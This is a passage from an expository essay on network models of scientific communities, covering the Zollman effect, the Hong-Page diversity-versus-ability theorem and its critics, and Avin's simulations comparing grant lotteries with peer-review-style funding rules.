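which gives q = 2b − 1. A researcher who starts at 0.6 therefore has a 20% chance of becoming certain. The treatment is better in 60% of such cases, and it is only in those that she becomes certain. So if it really is better, she recognizes this one time in three and gives up on it two times in three. In general, the chance of abandoning a better treatment is (1 − b)/b.

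In a complete network everyone has the same evidence, so testing ends only when that evidence has persuaded even the most optimistic member to stop. The highest of ten random beliefs is usually around 0.9, which makes the chance of abandonment about one in nine. Averaging over every possible set of beliefs gives an 11% chance of abandonment, and so an 89% chance of success.

If the ten researchers worked in complete isolation, each would recognize the better treatment only 31% of the time, but at least one would do so 97% of the time. In a complete network, the community depends on its most optimistic member, whereas a ring gives each member a nearly separate chance of recognizing the better treatment. Anyone in the ring who keeps testing eventually persuades the rest. For six people, the same calculation gives 81% for the complete network and 89% for at least one of six isolated researchers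 succeeding, and Zollman's six-person networks all fall roughly within that range.

More reliable networks tend to be slower. The six-person networks took from a few hundred to more than a thousand rounds to reach the truth, and a small gain in reliability could require a large increase in time. Four of the five most reliable networks had so few connections that removing any one of them would have cut the group in two, while the five fastest had all or nearly all possible connections. If the old option is better, every network finds this out, and those with more connections do so sooner.

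### Stubborn researchers and stomach ulcers

Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, found that a community can also keep a doubtful option in use, and so preserve the division of labor, if its members start with extreme beliefs. In this version the researchers are uncertain about both options, and a belief about an option works like a record of past patients. A doctor who starts with a record of three recoveries and one failure expects the pill to work 75% of the time. If she then sees 40 recoveries in 100 patients, her estimate falls to 41%. A stubborn doctor with a record of 300 recoveries and 100 failures also starts at 75%, but the same result lowers his estimate only to 68%. If he expects the other pill to work half the time, he will keep prescribing this one until he has seen more than ten such results.

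However, Zollman found that a community with both stubborn members and limited communication goes on disagreeing indefinitely and never settles on the better option. He wanted diversity to last only long enough for people to test each option properly, and then to end in agreement.

Zollman's historical example is the long neglect of the bacterial theory of ulcers. He argues that if Palmer's 1954 study had spread more slowly, or if some researchers had been too stubborn to accept it, somebody might have kept looking for bacteria and found the cause sooner. But papers on ulcers from the decade before Palmer's article suggest that researchers had already given up on bacteria, in which case the rapid spread of his results did not cause the mistake. Without the ulcer case, it is hard to find a clear historical example in which sharing too much evidence led a science astray.

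### When the effect disappears

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, varied the settings of Zollman's model and found that sharing less evidence helps only in a narrow range of settings where learning is especially hard. If the old treatment works 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%, 46% of studies that give the new treatment to 1,000 patients will show fewer than 500 recoveries and so point the wrong way. If the new treatment works 51% of the time, 25% will. At 60%, almost none will, so a complete network has almost no misleading evidence to spread. With ten researchers, the complete network's disadvantage shrinks as the difference between the treatments grows, and disappears before that difference reaches ten percentage points.

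This makes the effect hard to use. On easy problems, restricting communication only slows people down. On hard problems it helps, but Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor point out that it withholds data from researchers where good data is scarcest. Anyone who wanted to restrict communication would also have to know beforehand which kind of problem the community faced. Still, the narrow range of problems where restriction helps may include many of the questions scientists argue about, since they usually settle the easy ones quickly.

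Other critics have changed the structure of the model. In *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction*, Daniel Frey and Dunja Šešelja altered Zollman's assumptions about how theories succeed, how scientists interact and how they choose what to work on. They found that the effect of connections depends heavily on these assumptions. *An argumentative agent-based model of scientific inquiry* (Borg, Frey et al. 2018) describes a different kind of model, which Frey and Šešelja built with two colleagues. In this model, a theory is a tree of hypotheses that researchers explore one by one. A researcher who discovers an objection to her hypothesis looks for a reply before she considers switching theories, and she switches only when a rival has clearly more hypotheses that survive objections. Reading colleagues' results takes time away from research.

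In this model, communities that shared all their results were about as successful as those that shared only some, and in some cases finished faster. Communities whose groups shared nothing did worst. The disagreement with Zollman comes partly from how the two models define success. Zollman counts a run as successful only if everyone comes to accept the better option, while Borg and colleagues require only that no other theory has more followers than the best one. But the researchers in Borg and colleagues' model also have a good reason to persist with a theory in trouble, which protects the theory even when groups share everything.

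Some models replace the choice between two pills with a problem whose solution consists of many choices that affect one another. Researchers who improve one choice at a time can then get stuck on a mediocre solution that no single change improves. In simulations of such problems by David Lazer and Allan Friedman (2007), less connected groups took longer but reached better solutions. *Network Structure shapes the Impact of Diversity in Collective Learning* (Baumann, Czaplicka and Rahwan, 2023) reports the same pattern among 1,000 simulated people who copy their best neighbor. More connections always helped them reach the best solution sooner on simple problems, but led groups with identical skills to worse solutions on complex ones. A mix of skills can reverse this effect. Zollman (2025) now concludes that there is no simple relationship between the structure of a network and what its members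 come to believe, because it depends on the kind of problem they face.

### Experiments with people

Simulated researchers copy and explore by fixed rules, which people may not follow. Wu and O'Connor describe an experiment by Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd (2016), in which teams of six developed technologies by building on their own earlier inventions. Failing to explore early closed off later possibilities. Teams whose six members could all see every invention failed to discover the most advanced technologies. Less connected teams were much more likely to discover them, because small subgroups followed different paths and later combined what they had found.

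Winter Mason and Duncan Watts (2012) found the opposite in experiments where groups of sixteen people searched for good solutions to a complex problem. The better connected groups did better, even though the problem had features that should have favored poorly connected ones. Mason and Watts attribute this to how individuals decided when to explore and when to copy, which changed with the network. Unlike the simulated people in many models, participants did not always copy the best solution they could see.

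Kevin Boudreau and Karim Lakhani (2015) ran a larger test, in which 733 programmers competed to develop an algorithm. According to *Social Centralization and Semantic Collapse* (Li, Wu and Evans 2020), programmers who shared their intermediate code quickly converged on the most successful recent advances, while those who competed without communicating pursued a much wider range of approaches.

In the experiments by Derex and Boyd and by Boudreau and Lakhani, sharing intermediate results narrowed what people tried. This doesn't establish that narrowing is always harmful. Boudreau and Lakhani's result concerns the variety of approaches, and a community can reasonably give up variety if it has found a good approach and only needs to refine it. These findings do conflict with Mason and Watts's, but the conflict may depend on whether people can undo an early choice. In Derex and Boyd's task, a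 team that copied too soon could not go back. Fast copying is less dangerous if people can return to an approach they passed over. In all of these tasks, people also learn quickly and accurately how well they are doing, which rarely happens in research.

A study of real science by Valentin Danchev, Andrey Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), recounted by Li and colleagues, comes closer. Danchev and his coauthors collected claims about how drugs affect genes from thousands of papers and checked them against a very large automated experiment. Centralized research communities were much more likely to publish claims that agreed with their own earlier work, and those claims were less likely to hold up. The comparison can't show that centralization caused the errors, since easier questions may attract less centralized communities. But we would expect this pattern if people who work closely together spread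 one another's mistakes.

### Copying what looks successful

In Zollman's model, researchers exchange data and draw their own conclusions. Scientists also copy each other's conclusions, adopting a theory because it seems successful. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (Louis and Dubova, 2026) studies the effects of this copying in 2,301 simulations of 20 to 200 scientists each. The scientists sample a world that contains patches of regularity surrounded by noise, and each scientist's theory is a small neural network meant to summarize the observations. They share some data, and those whose theories fit the data poorly tend to copy parts of others' theories. The simulations vary how strongly scientists prefer to copy those who look most successful.

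Louis and Dubova could also measure how well each theory predicts parts of the world that nobody has observed yet, which real scientists can't do. Scientists in the model almost always overestimated their theories, even when they learned nothing from one another, and they overestimated them by more when the problem had more variables. When they copied apparent success more strongly, their theories seemed better on average but were actually very slightly worse. The worst theories improved, while the best became a good deal worse. The correlation between the strength of the preference for apparent success and a theory's actual performance was −0.05 for the average theory, +0.36 for the worst theories and −0.57 for the best.

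Copying removed bad theories, but it also made theories within a community so alike that members were unlikely to find a better one. This happened even in communities that were good at recognizing the best theories. Their best theories had a median error of 88, compared with 68 in communities whose members copied at random. Louis and Dubova then used a computer search to find the habits that would make scientists' theories look most successful. The search led to strong copying and complicated theories, which fit the existing data closely. Compared with randomly chosen settings, this combination ranked at the 81st percentile for apparent success but the 32nd for actual success.

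Copying apparent success is harmful if one excellent theory is worth more than a hundred respectable ones, as in the search for a cure, but it may well be worthwhile if the aim is to avoid disasters, as in checking the safety of bridges. The simulations also have a serious limitation, as Louis and Dubova acknowledge. All the scientists in a run copy with the same strength, so we can't tell from the simulations how a community would do if most members copied and a few refused.

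Copying can also be harmful in two other models. In *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (Weatherall and O'Connor 2018), researchers share all their data with their neighbors but also get some satisfaction from doing what their neighbors do. They generally reach the truth less often than researchers who care only about the evidence. The paper's example is Ignaz Semmelweis, whose hospital clinic in Vienna had a death rate of about 10% from childbed fever until he made the student doctors wash their hands in 1847. The rate fell sharply, but his colleagues still rejected the practice. Jingyi Wu's *Better than Best* shows that a group whose members pick at random among the solutions better than their own can outperform a group whose members always adopt the best one available.

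Sharing evidence and copying choices carry different risks. When a foundation publishes its grant reports, others can judge the evidence for themselves, but a foundation that funds whatever another one funds adds money to an approach without adding independent judgment.

### From researchers to funders

None of the network models contains a funder, so any conclusion about funders is an inference. Suppose ten foundations each start with a random belief, as the agents in Zollman's model do, and pay laboratories to work on whichever treatment they currently think is better. They would find the better treatment 89% of the time if they all read one another's reports, and 97% of the time if each read only two others' reports. A single foundation with one random belief would find it only 31% of the time, no matter how many laboratories it paid, because half the time it would never try the new treatment.

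On these figures, having several independent opinions matters far more than keeping evidence separate. But the comparison is unfair to the single foundation because it assumes that the foundation only funds what currently looks best.

Zollman's researchers are short-sighted in the same way. They learn about a pill only as a side effect of prescribing what they already prefer. A funder can plan further ahead. Suppose ten doctors each treat ten patients per round, and the funder's belief in the new pill has fallen to 0.40. A short-sighted funder would stop all work on it. A far-sighted funder could pay one doctor to prescribe it for twenty more rounds, or 200 patients. If the pill works only 45% of the time, this loses about ten of a thousand expected recoveries. If it works 55% of the time, the trial gains ten recoveries and convinces the funder about nine times in ten. All ten doctors can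 then switch, which gains five recoveries in every later round. Even at a belief of 0.40, the expected gain exceeds the expected loss if work continues for just two rounds after the trial.

A doctor who considers only her own patients would need thirteen more rounds to make up for the expected loss, so without a funder she has good reason to leave the trial to a colleague, as Kummerfeld and Zollman argued. They also found that a community does better when its members occasionally test options they consider inferior. If each of ten doctors did so in one round out of twenty, at least one would test the unpopular pill in about 40% of rounds, and no single unlucky result could permanently end the research. Such a community has less need to restrict communication because it can recover from misleading evidence.

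### How a funder might schedule exploration

Wu and O'Connor ask which ways of keeping several approaches in use would work in practice. In decision theory, a simple and good strategy for one person facing a bandit problem is to choose the best-looking option most of the time and try the others with a small probability, which may decline as evidence accumulates. Wu and O'Connor think a funder can approximate this by giving most of its money to the most promising approaches and smaller amounts to the rest. The share for the rest should be larger when accuracy matters more than speed.

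Because switching approaches is costly, Wu and O'Connor suggest that a few laboratories work permanently on the less promising ones, with long-term grants to protect them. They also think it may be fair to compensate those researchers, because they are less likely to make a discovery and get credit for it. Where a field has several funders, they recommend that the funders coordinate, so that if one funds only one approach, others fund different ones. This doesn't necessarily require the funders to merge, but somebody has to keep track of all the results. Scientists don't reliably do this themselves, and some keep citing papers approvingly long after journals have retracted them.

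In medical research, doctors may ethically enroll patients in a trial only if they are genuinely uncertain which treatment is better, a principle known as equipoise. So the far-sighted funder above can't tell a doctor to prescribe a pill she believes is worse. But if doctors disagree, the funder can pay each to test the treatment she prefers, which is a good reason to preserve some disagreement. Wu and O'Connor accept that if hardly anyone believes in the new pill, the most informative trial may be unethical.

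All this assumes that the funder can tell which approaches are promising. When experts seriously disagree about that, Wu and O'Connor favor lotteries among applications that pass a minimum standard, possibly weighted toward the approaches that reviewers prefer. Zollman (2009) reached a similar conclusion about journals in *Optimal publishing strategies*. In his simulations, the best policy for keeping useful diversity was to publish relatively few papers and choose them at random from those above a threshold.

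Wu and O'Connor reject Zollman's other idea, that scientists should communicate less. Journals could publish more slowly and funders could pay for fewer conferences, but these measures would slow progress on easy problems, could leave a field permanently divided, and would violate the norm that academic scientists share their results. Wu and O'Connor make an exception for temporary separation. The Event Horizon Telescope, the project that produced images of a black hole, had four teams reconstruct the image in isolation, each using its own method, before comparing results. The teams' agreement was stronger evidence because they could not have influenced one another. A funder could do the same with two groups by fixing a date for them to share their results, which would cost little and keep most of the benefits of sharing.

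Keeping evidence secret, by contrast, can help those who keep it secret while harming everyone else. Wu modeled a community in which a small group, such as the scientists of a company, reads everyone's results but publishes none. The group reaches the truth more often than it otherwise would. The rest of the community has less evidence, so it spends longer testing poor options, and the group learns from those tests. This matters in practice because businesses fund 72% of research and development in the United States. Wu and O'Connor suggest requiring companies to share their results after a set period, since the delay would leave them some reason to do the research. By analogy, a foundation that reads others' reports but never publishes its own would benefit from their exploration while leaving them with less evidence.

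They also warn that research problems may be harder than the bandit model implies. Suppose the new pill is worse than the old one, and doctors slowly and correctly stop prescribing it. It might still be very effective in combination with some other therapy that nobody has tried yet. Even careful testing of the pill on its own would not reveal this, so a funder who ended the last project on it because the evidence was conclusive would never find out.

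## Does a varied group beat a group of the ablest?

The researchers in Zollman's model differ only in what they believe. Real researchers also use different methods, and a group may gain more from that variety than from its members' ability. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, take a pool of competent problem solvers and compare a group drawn from it at random with a group of its best members. The random group usually does better, a result they sum up as "diversity trumps ability".

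They use "diversity" to mean differences in how people represent a problem and search for solutions, not differences in race, sex or age. The result is nevertheless routinely cited in arguments about those too. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, mention a brief to the United States Supreme Court that used the result to support diversity in the armed forces. If it also held for research funding, it would be a strong argument for varied grant panels, and perhaps for having many funders.

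### Searching a ring

In the simulation, the possible solutions to a problem lie on a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver has three different step sizes between 1 and 12, in a fixed order. Solver (1, 4, 11) looks one point ahead and moves there if the value is higher. It then looks four points ahead from its current position, then eleven, then one again, and it stops when three looks in a row find no higher value. Its score is the average value at which it stops, over all 2,000 starting points.

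In a group, the first solver searches until she is stuck, the second continues from that point, and the members keep taking turns until nobody can find an improvement.

There are 1,320 possible solvers of this kind. In one typical run the best scored 87.3 and the worst 84.3. The ten best averaged 87.1 individually, and ten random solvers averaged 85.6. Working as groups, however, the ten best scored 93.2 and the ten random solvers 94.7. Averages over 50 runs show the same pattern:

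| Group size | Longest step | Group of the best | Random group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| 20 | 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| 10 | 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 |

The random group's lead shrinks when each group has twenty members, because a larger group of the best solvers is more varied. The lead grows when steps can be as long as 20, which makes 6,840 different solvers possible.

### Why the best get stuck together

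A ring of eight points is small enough to search by hand.

| Point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 20 | 50 | 30 | 40 | 90 | 80 | 55 | 100 |

Suppose each solver has two of the step sizes 1, 2 and 3, in a fixed order, which makes six possible solvers. Solver (1, 3) starts at point 1. One step ahead is point 2, worth 50, so she moves there. Three steps ahead of that is point 5, worth 90, so she moves again. One step ahead is point 6, worth 80, so she stays at point 5. Three steps ahead is point 8, the best on the ring, so she moves there.

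If she starts at point 6, she is stuck at once. The point one step ahead is worth 55, and three steps ahead takes her around the ring to point 1, worth 20. Solver (3, 1) also gets stuck at point 6, because she checks the same two points in the opposite order.

| Solver | Average score | Gets stuck below the top at |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 97.5 | point 6 |
| (3, 1) | 95.0 | point 6 |
| (2, 3) | 94.4 | point 7 |
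| (2, 1) | 91.3 | points 2 and 5 |
| (3, 2) | 88.8 | point 7 |
| (1, 2) | 85.0 | points 2 and 5 |

Together, the two best solvers score at most 97.5, the same as the best one scores alone. The two worst, (3, 2) and (1, 2), always reach 100 together. When (3, 2) is stuck at point 7, (1, 2) moves a single step to the top, and when (1, 2) is stuck at point 2 or 5, (3, 2) gets them out with a step of three. Of the fifteen possible pairs, twelve have all three step sizes between them and never fail.

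A solver's value to a group therefore depends on who is already in it, as Hong and Page emphasize. If the group already includes (1, 3), the second-best solver adds nothing, while the worst adds 2.5 points.

The same thing happens on the large ring. A point traps a group only if it is higher than every point the group can reach from it, so on a random ring a group with m different step sizes gets stuck at about one point in m + 1. Grim and colleagues list the nine best solvers on ten such rings. On one of these rings, all nine used steps of 4 and 12, and the group had only five of the twelve step sizes. It would therefore get stuck at about one point in six, or perhaps slightly fewer, since these steps suit that ring. Nine random solvers have about eleven sizes between them and get stuck at about one point in twelve.

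The best solver in the pool is only three points better than the worst, so a random group gives up very little individual ability to gain variety.

### What the theorem proves

Hong and Page also prove a theorem that is meant to explain the simulation. Its conditions are that no solver makes a solution worse, that no solver always finds the best solution, that for every solution short of the best, at least one solver in the pool can improve on it, and that one solver is better on average than each of the others. If these conditions hold and solvers are drawn from the pool at random, with repeats allowed, then with probability one there is a group size at which the random group beats an equally large group of the best solvers from some larger draw.

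The mathematician Abigail Thompson argues in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that this does little more than restate the conditions. She explains it using a die, which suits the six solvers on the small ring. Suppose each solver has a number, and each throw adds a copy of the solver whose number comes up. After fifty throws, there is a 99.9% chance that the group includes all six solvers, in which case it always reaches the top. If there are instead 10,000 throws and only the best fifty solvers are kept, about 1,700 of the throws produce a copy of (1, 3), the ablest solver, so the best fifty are all copies of it and score 97.5.

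The theorem thus compares the entire pool with many copies of one member. Its conclusion depends mainly on the premises that no individual is perfect, that the pool as a whole is perfect, and that copies of a solver are no better than one. Thompson points out that ten copies of an algorithm would paint the same wall of a house ten times, whereas ten people would not. She also found that the theorem was false as stated. If two solutions have the same value, a solver can move from the first to the second without improving anything, so the theorem must also assume that no two solutions have the same value.

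Hong and Page had acknowledged that identical best solvers were an artifact of the simple version they published. They say that in a more general version, the best solvers are similar but not necessarily identical. This makes the conclusion less trivial, but the conclusion still depends on a very large pool of solvers.

Romaniega (2023) takes the criticism further in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, showing that under the theorem's conditions a large enough random group always finds the best solution and agrees on it unanimously. Any doubt that real groups do this is therefore a reason to doubt the conditions too. He also shows that the theorem's result fails if two solvers tie for first place and each can improve on the solutions where the other gets stuck, because a group of the best solvers then always finds the best solution.

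His most useful observation is that the theorem doesn't answer the question Hong and Page begin with. They imagine an employer who has tested 1,000 applicants and must choose between twenty of the top scorers and twenty picked at random. The theorem compares the single best applicant with a group that has everything needed to beat her, and only the simulation compares two groups of twenty.

Romaniega then changes the assumptions so that group members can disagree and block one another. He compares a less varied group whose members never make a solution worse with a fully varied group that has lost a little ability, and proves that the abler group does better. He doesn't claim to have learned anything about society from this result, but it shows how easily a theorem of this kind can be made to favor either group.

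One of his objections is too strong. He says a random group can beat the best solver only if it includes her, and he gives an example with three solvers and four possible solutions. But in that example the other two solvers average 0.81 together, while the best solver averages 0.75 alone. On the small ring, the two worst solvers also beat the best one without including her.

### Randomness or variety?

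If the theorem is nearly empty, the claim that variety helps depends on the simulation. The theorem can't explain the simulation because, as Thompson shows, the simulation violates the theorem's conditions. With steps of up to 20, every solver gets stuck at the second-highest point on the ring unless the highest is among the next twenty points, which has about a 1% chance. About 95 of the 2,000 points trap every solver, by the one-in-(m + 1) rule.

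Thompson reproduced the simulation's result but explained it differently. She built groups of ten that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure, and every one did worse than the median of 200 random groups. She concluded that the random groups did well because of their randomness, which is known to improve many algorithms, and not because of their diversity.

Daniel Kuehn (2017) replied in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* that her criticisms were incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, but he thought her point about randomness was valuable for debates about democracy. Singer (2019), in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, defended the original explanation and argued that we need to be clearer about how we measure diversity.

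The measure does seem to be the problem. It compares two solvers' steps position by position, so it rates (1, 3) and (3, 1) as completely different even though they get stuck at the same point. A group can therefore get the highest possible rating while its members keep looking in the same places. Grim and colleagues instead built groups that had as many different step sizes as possible, and these clearly beat random groups. The benefit comes from covering more of the possible steps, and drawing people at random is an easy way to do that if nobody knows how they work. A funder who does know how applicants work can choose a varied group deliberately.

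### When ability carries over

Grim and colleagues confirmed the original result with groups of nine on 1,000 random rings. The random group averaged 94.82 against the best group's 92.53 and won 97.6% of the time. But the "best" solvers had mostly been lucky. All nine of the best solvers on one ring used steps of 4 and 12, but none of the best solvers on the next two rings used either. A solver's score on one random ring doesn't predict her score on another. We normally expect an expert's skill to carry over to new cases, so that someone who can judge the fuel efficiency of this year's cars can also judge next year's.

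Grim and colleagues made the rings smoother so that ability on one ring could carry over to others. They set random values only at scattered points and drew straight lines between them, so that neighboring points had similar values. The smoothing factor is the average distance between the scattered points. As this factor rose, solvers who did well on one ring began to do well on others. Nearly all the best solvers had a step of 1, which let them climb steadily uphill, and many also had a step of 12, which let them jump over a valley.

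On these smoother rings, the group of the best outscored the random group once the smoothing factor passed about 4, but only slightly. At a factor of 6, the group of the best scored 0.760 and the random group 0.756, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Other changes put the random group ahead again. At a smoothing factor of 8, the group of the best solvers won when the longest step was 12, but the random group won when it was 24. As a rough rule, the random group did better when the longest step was at least three times the smoothing factor. It also gained when the relay was replaced by a tournament, in which everyone searches from the same point at once and the whole group moves to the best point anyone has found. In tests with three, six and nine members, the best solvers did better in small groups and random solvers did better in large ones. Groups that mixed the two often did better than either.

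Lukas Wallrich (2022), in *Groups of diverse problem-solvers outperform groups of highest-ability problem-solvers*, replicated both the original model and the version with smoother rings and found that the varied groups usually did better.

Samuli Reijula and Jaakko Kuorikoski doubt that these models can settle the question. In *The diversity-ability trade-off in scientific problem solving* (2021), they argue that the problem-solving task is too impoverished for ability to mean much, even in the version with smoother rings, and they build a new version in which ability does mean something. In *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* (2022), they replicate both the ring model and another of Hong and Page's models, based on strings of binary digits. They conclude that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that neither model reliably shows when. Their complaint fits the original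 scores, in which only three points separated the best and worst of 1,320 solvers. The range among real scientists is nothing like that, and if the best solvers were thirty points ahead, replacing them with random solvers would hurt the group much more.

Experiments with people haven't settled the question. The philosopher Ophelia Deroy writes in the NOMIS Foundation's *Diversity discovers better problems, not just better solutions* (2021) that researchers have struggled to show that more diverse groups reliably produce better solutions. As the title suggests, she thinks diversity may help more in finding problems worth solving.

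### From problem solvers to grant panels

The model is closest to a laboratory or a team of engineers, whose members take over one another's half-finished work. Members of a grant panel usually read and rank finished proposals instead of improving them where a colleague got stuck.

The theorem cannot apply when a panel has only two options, such as funding a proposal or rejecting it, because its assumptions then contradict one another, as Weymark (2015) points out in *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy*. Suppose rejecting the proposal is wrong. Somebody in the pool must be able to improve on that decision, which here means choosing to fund the proposal. Since solvers never move from a better option to a worse one, that person is always right, but the theorem requires that nobody always be right. Duijf, in *Diversity and expertise in binary classification problems*,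 notes that nobody had systematically studied the tradeoff between diversity and expertise in small groups that discuss such yes-or-no questions, and proposes a separate model for them.

We could instead treat the whole portfolio as the solution. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten proposals out of a hundred, and a panel that starts from a draft list and lets each member suggest swaps searches them much like Hong and Page's relay. A varied panel might then find combinations that specialists in one method would never consider. Variety could also help a panel that invites proposals or designs a program, because its members have to think of projects as well as judge them.

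But even then, the panel would have to recognize an improvement. Hong and Page's solvers can read the exact value of any point they look at, whereas a panel may have to wait decades to learn what a project was worth. Mistakes can make variety harmful, because a group that considers more alternatives has more chances to move to a worse one. Suppose the solvers on the small ring see an improvement where there is none in one check out of ten. A group at the top with all three step sizes has a 27% chance of moving to a worse point by the time it has tried each size once, compared with 19% for a group with two.

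The panel's members also need to agree about what counts as better. If one prefers portfolio A to portfolio B and another prefers B to A, each will undo the other's swap. Disagreement about standards isn't always harmful, though. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* (2025) finds in a simulation that scientists who judge by different standards can, under certain conditions, reach more satisfying results than scientists who share the same ones. But this is a different argument for variety, and Hong and Page's model can't support it.

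A panel that averages its members' scores for each proposal isn't searching for anything. Whether variety helps depends on whether the members make the same errors.

If the panel is searching and can recognize improvements, the choice between varied and top-ranked members depends on whether the top-ranked ones are alike. In a pool of 1,320 solvers, the best ten nearly all use the same steps. In a field with thirty plausible reviewers, the best ten may already differ a good deal, and replacing some of them with random choices would lose ability without adding much variety. Hong and Page say that an ideal group would be both able and diverse, and that their result fails if the group is too large for its best members to become similar. Their random group is also drawn from a pool of competent solvers, so the result doesn't support choosing people regardless of competence.

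It is easier to argue that a varied panel beats one expert, because the expert only has to have a blind spot that somebody else on the panel lacks. The theorem guarantees such a blind spot by assuming that no solver is perfect. Thompson notes that a solver who checks every point on Hong and Page's ring is an obvious exception, and no group could beat her. Real experts are never perfect, but some may know a problem's possible solutions so thoroughly that the rest of the panel has nothing to add.

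Separate funders fit the model less closely because they don't hand over unfinished searches, but they can still gain from variety if the field can compare their results. Suppose two funders separately back the two worst solvers on the small ring, (1, 2) and (3, 2), and the field then adopts the better result. From point 4, one solver stops at 90 and the other at 55, so the field gets 90, whereas the two working as a relay would have reached 100. Averaged over every starting point, the separate funders reach 98.75, compared with 100 for the relay and 97.5 if the funders had backed the two best solvers. As with transient diversity, the gain comes only if people eventually adopt the better result. If each funder judges only its own project, the averages are 85.0 and 88.8.

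## What happens in simulations when a funder chooses the projects?

In the models of Kitcher, Zollman, and Hong and Page, researchers decide for themselves what to work on. Many academic scientists can't, because their projects usually need grants. Some simulations therefore include a funding agency and compare rules for choosing among proposals, such as funding the most promising work, drawing lots, or giving everyone a little money. These simulations use an epistemic landscape, a map on which each point is a possible project and the point's height is the project's value.

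### Followers and mavericks

*Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon 2009) introduced these maps. Neighboring squares on the grid represent similar projects with similar values, so the map consists of smooth hills. Each scientist stands on a square and moves one square per turn. Only the first visit to a square adds to the community's knowledge.

Scientists called "controls" ignore everyone else, walking straight ahead and changing direction when the ground falls. Followers move to the most valuable neighboring square that a colleague has already visited. Mavericks head for squares nobody has visited. Communities of followers did much worse than communities of controls, while mavericks did better than controls, whether alone or mixed with followers. Since original work often takes a lot of effort, Weisberg and Muldoon recommended a mixture of mavericks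 and followers.

Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, traced Weisberg and Muldoon's conclusions to errors. They argue that seeking novelty need not be the best strategy, and that Weisberg and Muldoon had shown no epistemic reason to divide the labor. In their version of the model, a community in which everyone uses a single strategy, called swarming, can outperform one with a mixture of strategies. But Sakamoto (2023), in *Is Lottery a Better Way of Resource Distribution Than Baseline Funding?*, points out that this comparison is unfair, because swarmers sense the direction of the nearest peak with a probability of 1.5% to 3%, while followers and mavericks never do.

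Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, noticed that the original model implies that everyone should be a maverick. She attributes this to implausible assumptions, including the rule that scientists can only move to an adjacent square. In her own model, scientists can jump further, and a mixture of people who explore and people who follow up does help, with one restriction. Pöyhönen (2017) made the landscape slightly rugged, let each visit use up only part of a project's value, and judged communities by the total value they collected. He also found that a mixture of strategies can help.

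Even if a mixture of both types is best, scientists' own incentives are unlikely to maintain it, according to work by Remco Heesen (2019) that Sakamoto cites. A funder can influence the division of labor more directly by choosing which projects go ahead.

### One agency in charge of the map

The philosopher Shahar Avin adds such a funder in *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* (2019). Each simulation uses a new random map with one hill for every 100 squares and one researcher for every 200, so a map of 100 by 100 squares has 100 hills and 50 researchers. The researchers start on random squares with grants lasting two to seven years. When a grant ends, the researcher adds her project's value to the community's total and competes for a new grant by proposing the most valuable project next to it. The simulation runs for 50 years, and the best funding rule is the one that accumulates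 the most value.

About a fifth of the grants end each year, and the agency awards the same number again. The candidates are the researchers whose grants have ended, plus enough newcomers with projects on random squares to make the pool as large as the whole community. With 50 researchers, about ten seek renewal each year and compete with forty newcomers for ten grants. Avin compares five ways of choosing among the candidates.

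| Rule | Who gets the grants |
|---|---|
| Ideal selection | The candidates with the most valuable projects anywhere on the map, which no real agency could know |
| Visible selection | The candidates with the most valuable projects within two steps of past or present work; Avin's stand-in for peer review |
| Lottery | Candidates picked at random |
| Old boys | The original researchers, for the whole 50 years |
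| Half-and-half (Avin's "triage") | Half by visible selection, half by lottery among projects the agency can't judge |

Under visible selection, the agency rejects any project more than two steps away without considering its merits. Researchers can move only one step at a time. Avin estimates, from an experiment on how reviewers score unfamiliar proposals, that projects two steps apart share a quarter to a half of their content.

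This rule shuts out nearly all the newcomers at first. One project makes 21 squares visible, so 50 researchers scattered at random reveal about 10% of the map. In the first years only about four of the forty newcomers are eligible, while the ten people seeking renewal always are because they have moved only one step, so the agency chooses ten of about fourteen. A lottery chooses from all fifty with equal probability, so about eight of the ten grants go to newcomers, and about seven of those support work that a visible-selection agency would have ruled ineligible. A researcher who moves one step also reveals at most seven new squares, compared with 21 for a newcomer on unexplored ground.

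A project's value can change in three ways. Finishing a project reduces its value to zero, because repeating a discovery adds nothing. A breakthrough, meaning a project worth more than 70% of the highest value on the map, lowers the value of similar projects by making them less novel. A breakthrough also opens a new avenue of research, which appears as a new hill in a random place.

### Which rule wins

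The choice of rule matters on maps of 100 by 100 squares or more. If finished projects lose their value but nothing else changes, ideal selection does best, and the lottery often beats visible selection. When all three kinds of change occur, the lottery and the half-and-half rule do about as well as ideal selection on large maps, within the variation between runs. The old boys rule and visible selection accumulate less.

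Drawing lots can match the ideal agency's perfect knowledge because the agency knows only what a project would be worth if finished today, and that value can fall in the two to seven years the researcher takes to finish it. As I read the model, crowding causes these losses. The agency sends several people to the same high hill, and when one of them makes a breakthrough, the others' unfinished projects lose value.

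 The newcomers in a lottery land all over the map and get in one another's way less often.

Avin also considered a funder who has to justify every grant to taxpayers. Visible selection guarded better against poor individual projects when only finished work lost value, but that advantage nearly vanished when all three changes applied. Renewal rates were a poor sign of success. The old boys and visible selection renewed many grants but accumulated little value, while ideal selection, the lottery and the half-and-half rule renewed few and accumulated a lot. Avin concedes that the model favors turnover, because breakthroughs lower the value of nearby work and raise the value of distant work.

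### How far a funder has to see

On a map of 150 by 150 squares with all three changes, the lottery beats visible selection when the agency can see two or three steps from past work. Avin accepts that the lottery's lead is less secure if the agency sees further, though half-and-half still beats visible selection at four or five steps. The number of steps matters mainly because it determines how much of the map the agency can judge at the start, when there is one researcher per 200 squares.

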